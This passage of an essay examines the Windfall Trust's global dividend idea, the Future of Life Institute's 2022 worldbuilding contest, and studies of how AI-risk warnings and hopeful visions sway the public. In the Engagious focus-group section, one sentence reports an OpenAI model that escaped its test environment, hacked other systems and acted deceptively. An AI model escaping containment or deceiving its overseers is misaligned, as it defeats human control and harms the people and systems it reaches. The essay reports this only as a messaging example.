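| The public takes shares in companies likely to gain from AI | It must act early, before anyone knows which companies those are |
| Companies that automate many jobs pay into the fund to keep their access to advanced AI | AI providers would have to enforce this together, and their customers would have to accept it |
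| Governments tax gains from AI, or income from capital, and pass on part of the money | Governments would find it hard to coordinate |

*Funding options for a global dividend, with the weaknesses that Yelizarova identifies.*

The small size of the payments is also a problem. World output is somewhat over $110 trillion a year. The usual example of a threshold for the Windfall Clause is 1% of that, or about $140 for each of the world's eight billion people, and a company that reached the threshold would hand over only part of it. Yelizarova would start with the poorest communities, where small payments matter most. She also expects AI to create a great deal of new wealth and to lower prices, so that modest payments would buy more. This expectation is the most optimistic part of her scenario, and if it proves wrong, the dividend will be small for a long time.

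### A draft before the crisis

Yelizarova concedes that the politics look unpromising. Based on her reading of history, she relies on a crisis to change them, and wants "a draft on the table" by then. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that nobody will adopt a global dividend now, but it explains less well why anyone would choose this draft later. The Windfall Clause has been available for several years, and according to Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, it has "mostly sat on the shelf".

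Her original plan for the Trust went beyond a draft. Foresight Institute's summary of her talk, *Windfall Trust*, lists a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and an Islamic endowment among the possible legal forms. According to the summary, the fund would be useful even if no company ever owed it a windfall, because it could deliver a global basic income. An institution that can already pay people is much easier to expand in an emergency than a document.

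By 2026 the Trust was concentrating on advice to governments. CSIS describes it, under Adrian Brown, as a "policy accelerator". Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents the Atlas as a starting point for officials who have no established plan for large-scale economic disruption. On 29 and 30 July, the Trust and Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, brought 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations to Washington. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* explains that participants considered two versions of 2030, one with gradual disruption and one in which jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and worked backwards to steps for 2026 that would make sense in both. This is backcasting from plausible futures rather than a desirable one, and it avoids the problem of easy values because a proposal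 has to work in the harder future too.

Participants liked the idea of taxing AI wealth but couldn't agree on how to do it. Some participants discussing the US resisted government stakes in AI companies, an idea close to one of Yelizarova's funding options. Partnership on AI doesn't list a global dividend among the ideas with stronger support. Many participants worried that nothing they had discussed was big enough for the fast scenario.

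They also argued about Yelizarova's reading of history. Some groups wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance when conditions got bad enough. Others objected that governments have only built such policies after a crisis forced them to. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic has proposed something similar: wage insurance and capital accounts now, more generous unemployment insurance if joblessness reaches recession levels, and payments resembling a basic income only if it goes beyond anything seen before. A trigger would save months of argument in an emergency, but legislators would have to pass it in advance, and they have seldom shown that much foresight. Yelizarova's draft would require far less of them, but it would leave the hardest decisions until the worst time to make them.

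National schemes are easier to adopt because each needs only one government. In August, the British MP Byrne (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that South Korea's prime minister proposed linking a basic income to taxes on AI wealth. A global dividend would need many governments to choose the same draft at once, when each is short of money and has its own unemployed to support. At Bretton Woods, Yelizarova's best example of countries managing this, drafts were ready because John Maynard Keynes and the American official Harry Dexter White had worked on rival plans for years. The conference mostly followed White's plan, and the United States was by far the richest country there.

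## Hopeful visions alongside warnings about risk

Yelizarova values stories about real AI risks as well as hopeful ones. In her interview with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), she objects only to a "doom-and-gloom approach". FLI also has both aims. In its launch post for the contest, it says that half of its mission is reducing large-scale risks and the other half is getting technology to benefit all life on Earth, though people often take it for an "existential risk organisation".

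FLI claims that warnings work badly unless they are paired with a hopeful vision of the future. If that is true, worldbuilding is useful even to people who care only about preventing disaster.

### Why FLI thinks warnings need hope

In its launch post, the Future of Life Institute argues that dystopian films make a danger easy to imagine, and that people then react to the possibility of it while paying little attention to how likely it is. They might feel much the same about a 1% chance of disaster as about a 30% chance, to use illustrative numbers, and might turn against the technology altogether.

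Communicators often pair a warning with a solution. FLI thinks this isn't enough, because making disaster less likely gives people no reason to accept the risk that remains. People get into cars despite the danger because they want to go somewhere. FLI therefore wants to describe the benefits of AI too, but finds this difficult because few people have worked out what a good future with AGI would look like. It hoped the winning worlds would supply some ideas.

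This reasoning suits most technologies better than it suits AGI. If the possible harm is extinction, even a small chance may be a good reason to reject the technology, so people who react to the mere possibility aren't obviously making a mistake. An attractive vision of the future could also persuade them to accept too much risk. In early 2022 FLI treated public opposition to a technology as an unwanted side effect of frightening messages, but it has since campaigned for a pause and then a prohibition, which need some opposition to succeed.

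### What tests of AI messages have found

Frightening messages may have too little effect, though FLI worried about the opposite. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

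Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. Films like *The Terminator* give people something to picture, but they also make the danger look like a blockbuster plot. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations. Their method only ranks messages against one another, so the existential-risk messages may still have persuaded people. All six of their themes were harms, so the study doesn't show how a hopeful message would have done.

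Warnings of catastrophe do have some effect on people's views of AI. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the US and the UK for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Each participant saw five news headlines about AI's catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. In the first and third experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

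Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for the common criticism that such warnings distract people from present harms like bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction for the number of tests. In the third, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

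Their results also count somewhat against FLI's claim about probability. Participants thought catastrophe less likely than present harms, but expected roughly the same impact from either if it happened. They evidently distinguished likelihood from severity, although they had read only a few headlines, which are much less vivid than a film.

A longer explanation might move people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among 89 people surveyed before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard, the median estimate of the chance of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. But people who start at 50% and go to such a talk are not typical, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper.

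*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna's summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, describes the closest test of pairing a warning with hope. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article about how AI could cause a catastrophe. One article was purely frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

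The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Nine percent of its readers chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant differences between them.

Johanna's hopeful article was the kind of solution message that FLI considers inadequate, yet it won about as much support for regulation as the fearful article. Johanna thinks this was partly because readers found the hopeful article more credible and became more confident that regulation would work. However, readers who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause, which is awkward for an organisation that wants both to inspire hope and to slow AI down. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without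 firm hypotheses and that, because it used only one article for each mood, some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

Hopeful messages also have to be believable. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups that recorded their reactions as they listened to scripts. One script made the techno-optimists' case against the safety campaigners. Participants doubted its promises about health, long life, food and the economy, and did not accept AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

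The case for catastrophic risk had the same problem at first. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, Engagious replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Participants then found the future risks much more plausible. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, a hopeful vision might also benefit from a real example, and Alaska's oil dividend is probably more convincing than a promise of abundance.

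These tests give some support to pairing a warning with something constructive. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. But the constructive part has usually been a safeguard or a law. None of these studies tested FLI's proposal, which was to pair a warning with a description of a good future.

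### Whether an appealing future is propaganda

Czynski, who had called the contest's rules contradictory, also thought the exercise dishonest. In the discussion under the Future of Life Institute's launch post, Czynski drew on "Eutopia is Scary", an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (a eutopia is a good place). Yudkowsky imagines that Benjamin Franklin, if he saw the present day, would probably agree that life had improved but would also be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". By the same reasoning, a truly good future would frighten people now. The contest asked for futures that looked both good and familiar, so Czynski concluded that every entry would be false, that using one to win people over would be lying, and that, worse, the institute might come to believe it.

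A contestant answered that it was more honest to describe a good future as basically good and a little strange, and that the alternatives were worse. People who know where they want to take humanity could keep quiet about it, advertise a pleasant destination while heading for another, or describe the real one in such alarming terms that the public rejects something it would have liked. Telling America's founders that their descendants would sit in front of machines all day and eat packaged food from factories would be accurate, but it would give them a poor idea of whether life had got better. The contestant also pointed out that the contest only asked about 2045.

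Czynski replied that there might be no way to put a good but very alien future into words that appeal to people today, and accepted that keeping quiet was roughly the right policy. Keeping quiet avoids propaganda, but it has a serious drawback, because people can't object to a planned future they never hear about.

The worry about selection is harder to answer, because one of FLI's four goals for the contest was to improve its messaging, and anyone who chooses worlds for that purpose has a reason to prefer pleasant ones. The contestant conceded that if the most plausible route to a good future were one FLI would not publish, entrants would write about a less plausible one. FLI doesn't seem to have excluded everything unpleasant when choosing finalists, since one finalist was surprised by how dystopian many of the stories were, with their giant corporations and climate crisis. A fair description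 of a hopeful world should include anything its readers would probably hate.

### Whether hope speeds up the race

The companies racing to build AGI also have hopeful visions. A 2023 article in Salon quotes the investor Marc Andreessen on curing all diseases and travelling between the stars, and Altman on abundance "at a scale that is difficult to imagine". The article argues that people who expect an almost unlimited reward can excuse nearly any harm on the way to it. Its examples include AI companies taking other people's work without permission and relying on workers who earned $1.32 an hour to sort through horrific material.

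Most of the Salon article is an interview with Monika Bielskyte, a futures consultant who objects that utopias usually have no place for disabled, queer and other marginalised people. But she also complains that endless dystopias make people feel powerless to change anything, which is very close to Yelizarova's first premise. Her alternative, which she calls "protopia", is to design futures with the people most exposed to harm. The contest's open invitation was a step in that direction, though inviting people to enter gives them much less power than putting them in charge.

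The article shows that people in the race make utopian promises, but not that the promises drive the race. Bielskyte suspects that some technology billionaires use the promises as cover for making money, in which case they would presumably race anyway. The promises' effect on customers and voters may be more important. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 American adults either no message or a short text about AI's environmental benefits or harms. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by about 15 points. It also raised willingness to pay for an AI chatbot by 8 points, even though the text was about energy use in buildings, so good news about one use of AI can apparently make people keener on another. Support for regulating AI companies fell by about 4 points on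 a scale from −100 to 100, which could be chance.

This is a particular problem for the 2022 contest, because nobody could submit a hopeful vision of 2045 in which humanity had decided not to build AGI.

AI Pathways (2025), a Foresight Institute project that the Future of Life Institute includes in its work on positive futures, offers two alternative futures. In one, people use advanced but controllable AI tools that speed up progress without replacing humans. The other, "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), favours technology that protects people and keeps power widely spread. Someone could want either future without wanting any company to win the race to AGI.

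But anyone describing the tool future has to explain why nobody in it builds the uncontrollable systems, because a company that replaced its staff with AGI might easily outcompete one whose staff used tools. The tool future therefore probably depends on the kind of limits that risk-focused campaigners ask for. Describing it gives people who accept those limits an idea of what they would still gain from AI.

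### Whether disasters unite people better

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction or permanent tyranny would be a disaster, but people disagree about what makes a good life. An organisation that wants as many allies as possible might therefore do better to stick to warnings. Yelizarova accepts much of this argument's premise, acknowledging how hard it is to agree on a desirable future.

FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is good evidence for this objection. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially every mental task, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry, who would probably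 struggle to agree on the kind of future a contest entry describes.

Yet a coalition may not need to agree on the disaster either. In its first round, Engagious found that participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. People can apparently back the same rule for different reasons, some of which could be hopeful.

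The Statement's condition of public support also makes Yelizarova's fifth premise more important, because people can't sensibly agree to superintelligence without some idea of how they would live with it. If scientists agreed that it was safe, a coalition united only by "not yet" would have to argue about what it wanted. Worldbuilding could reveal those disagreements earlier, when there is more time to deal with them. But fewer people would probably have signed the Statement if it had included a detailed utopia.

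### How FLI has combined the two

FLI has mostly kept its detailed visions separate from its campaigns, which contain only a little hope. Its March 2023 open letter asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and ended by hoping for a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the benefits of the systems it already has. The Statement on Superintelligence begins by acknowledging that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity.

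Projects such as Tomorrow's AI contain the detail. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists it under August 2025, two months before the Statement. The website has 13 interactive scenarios of how advanced AI could change the world "for better or worse", and FLI invites readers to decide which paths humanity should follow. Because readers can compare good outcomes with bad ones, the project is harder to call propaganda than a contest that ruled out dystopias. But FLI chose the scenarios, and it is not neutral about where AI should go, since it campaigns for a prohibition.

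FLI's idea of a hopeful future also seems to have changed. Aguirre helped present the 2022 contest, but his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argued against building AGI, at least for now, and for powerful tools that people can control. This vision fits a campaign for limits much better than a collection of happy worlds with AGI does.

Yelizarova made her case for worldbuilding in 2022, before the open letter and the Statement, so her remarks do not show whether she supports a pause or a prohibition. Her argument is compatible with both, since people can want a good future with AGI and still think companies are building it too fast. Her global dividend is meant for a world where AI already does much of the work, and people might need it most if the campaigns for limits fail.
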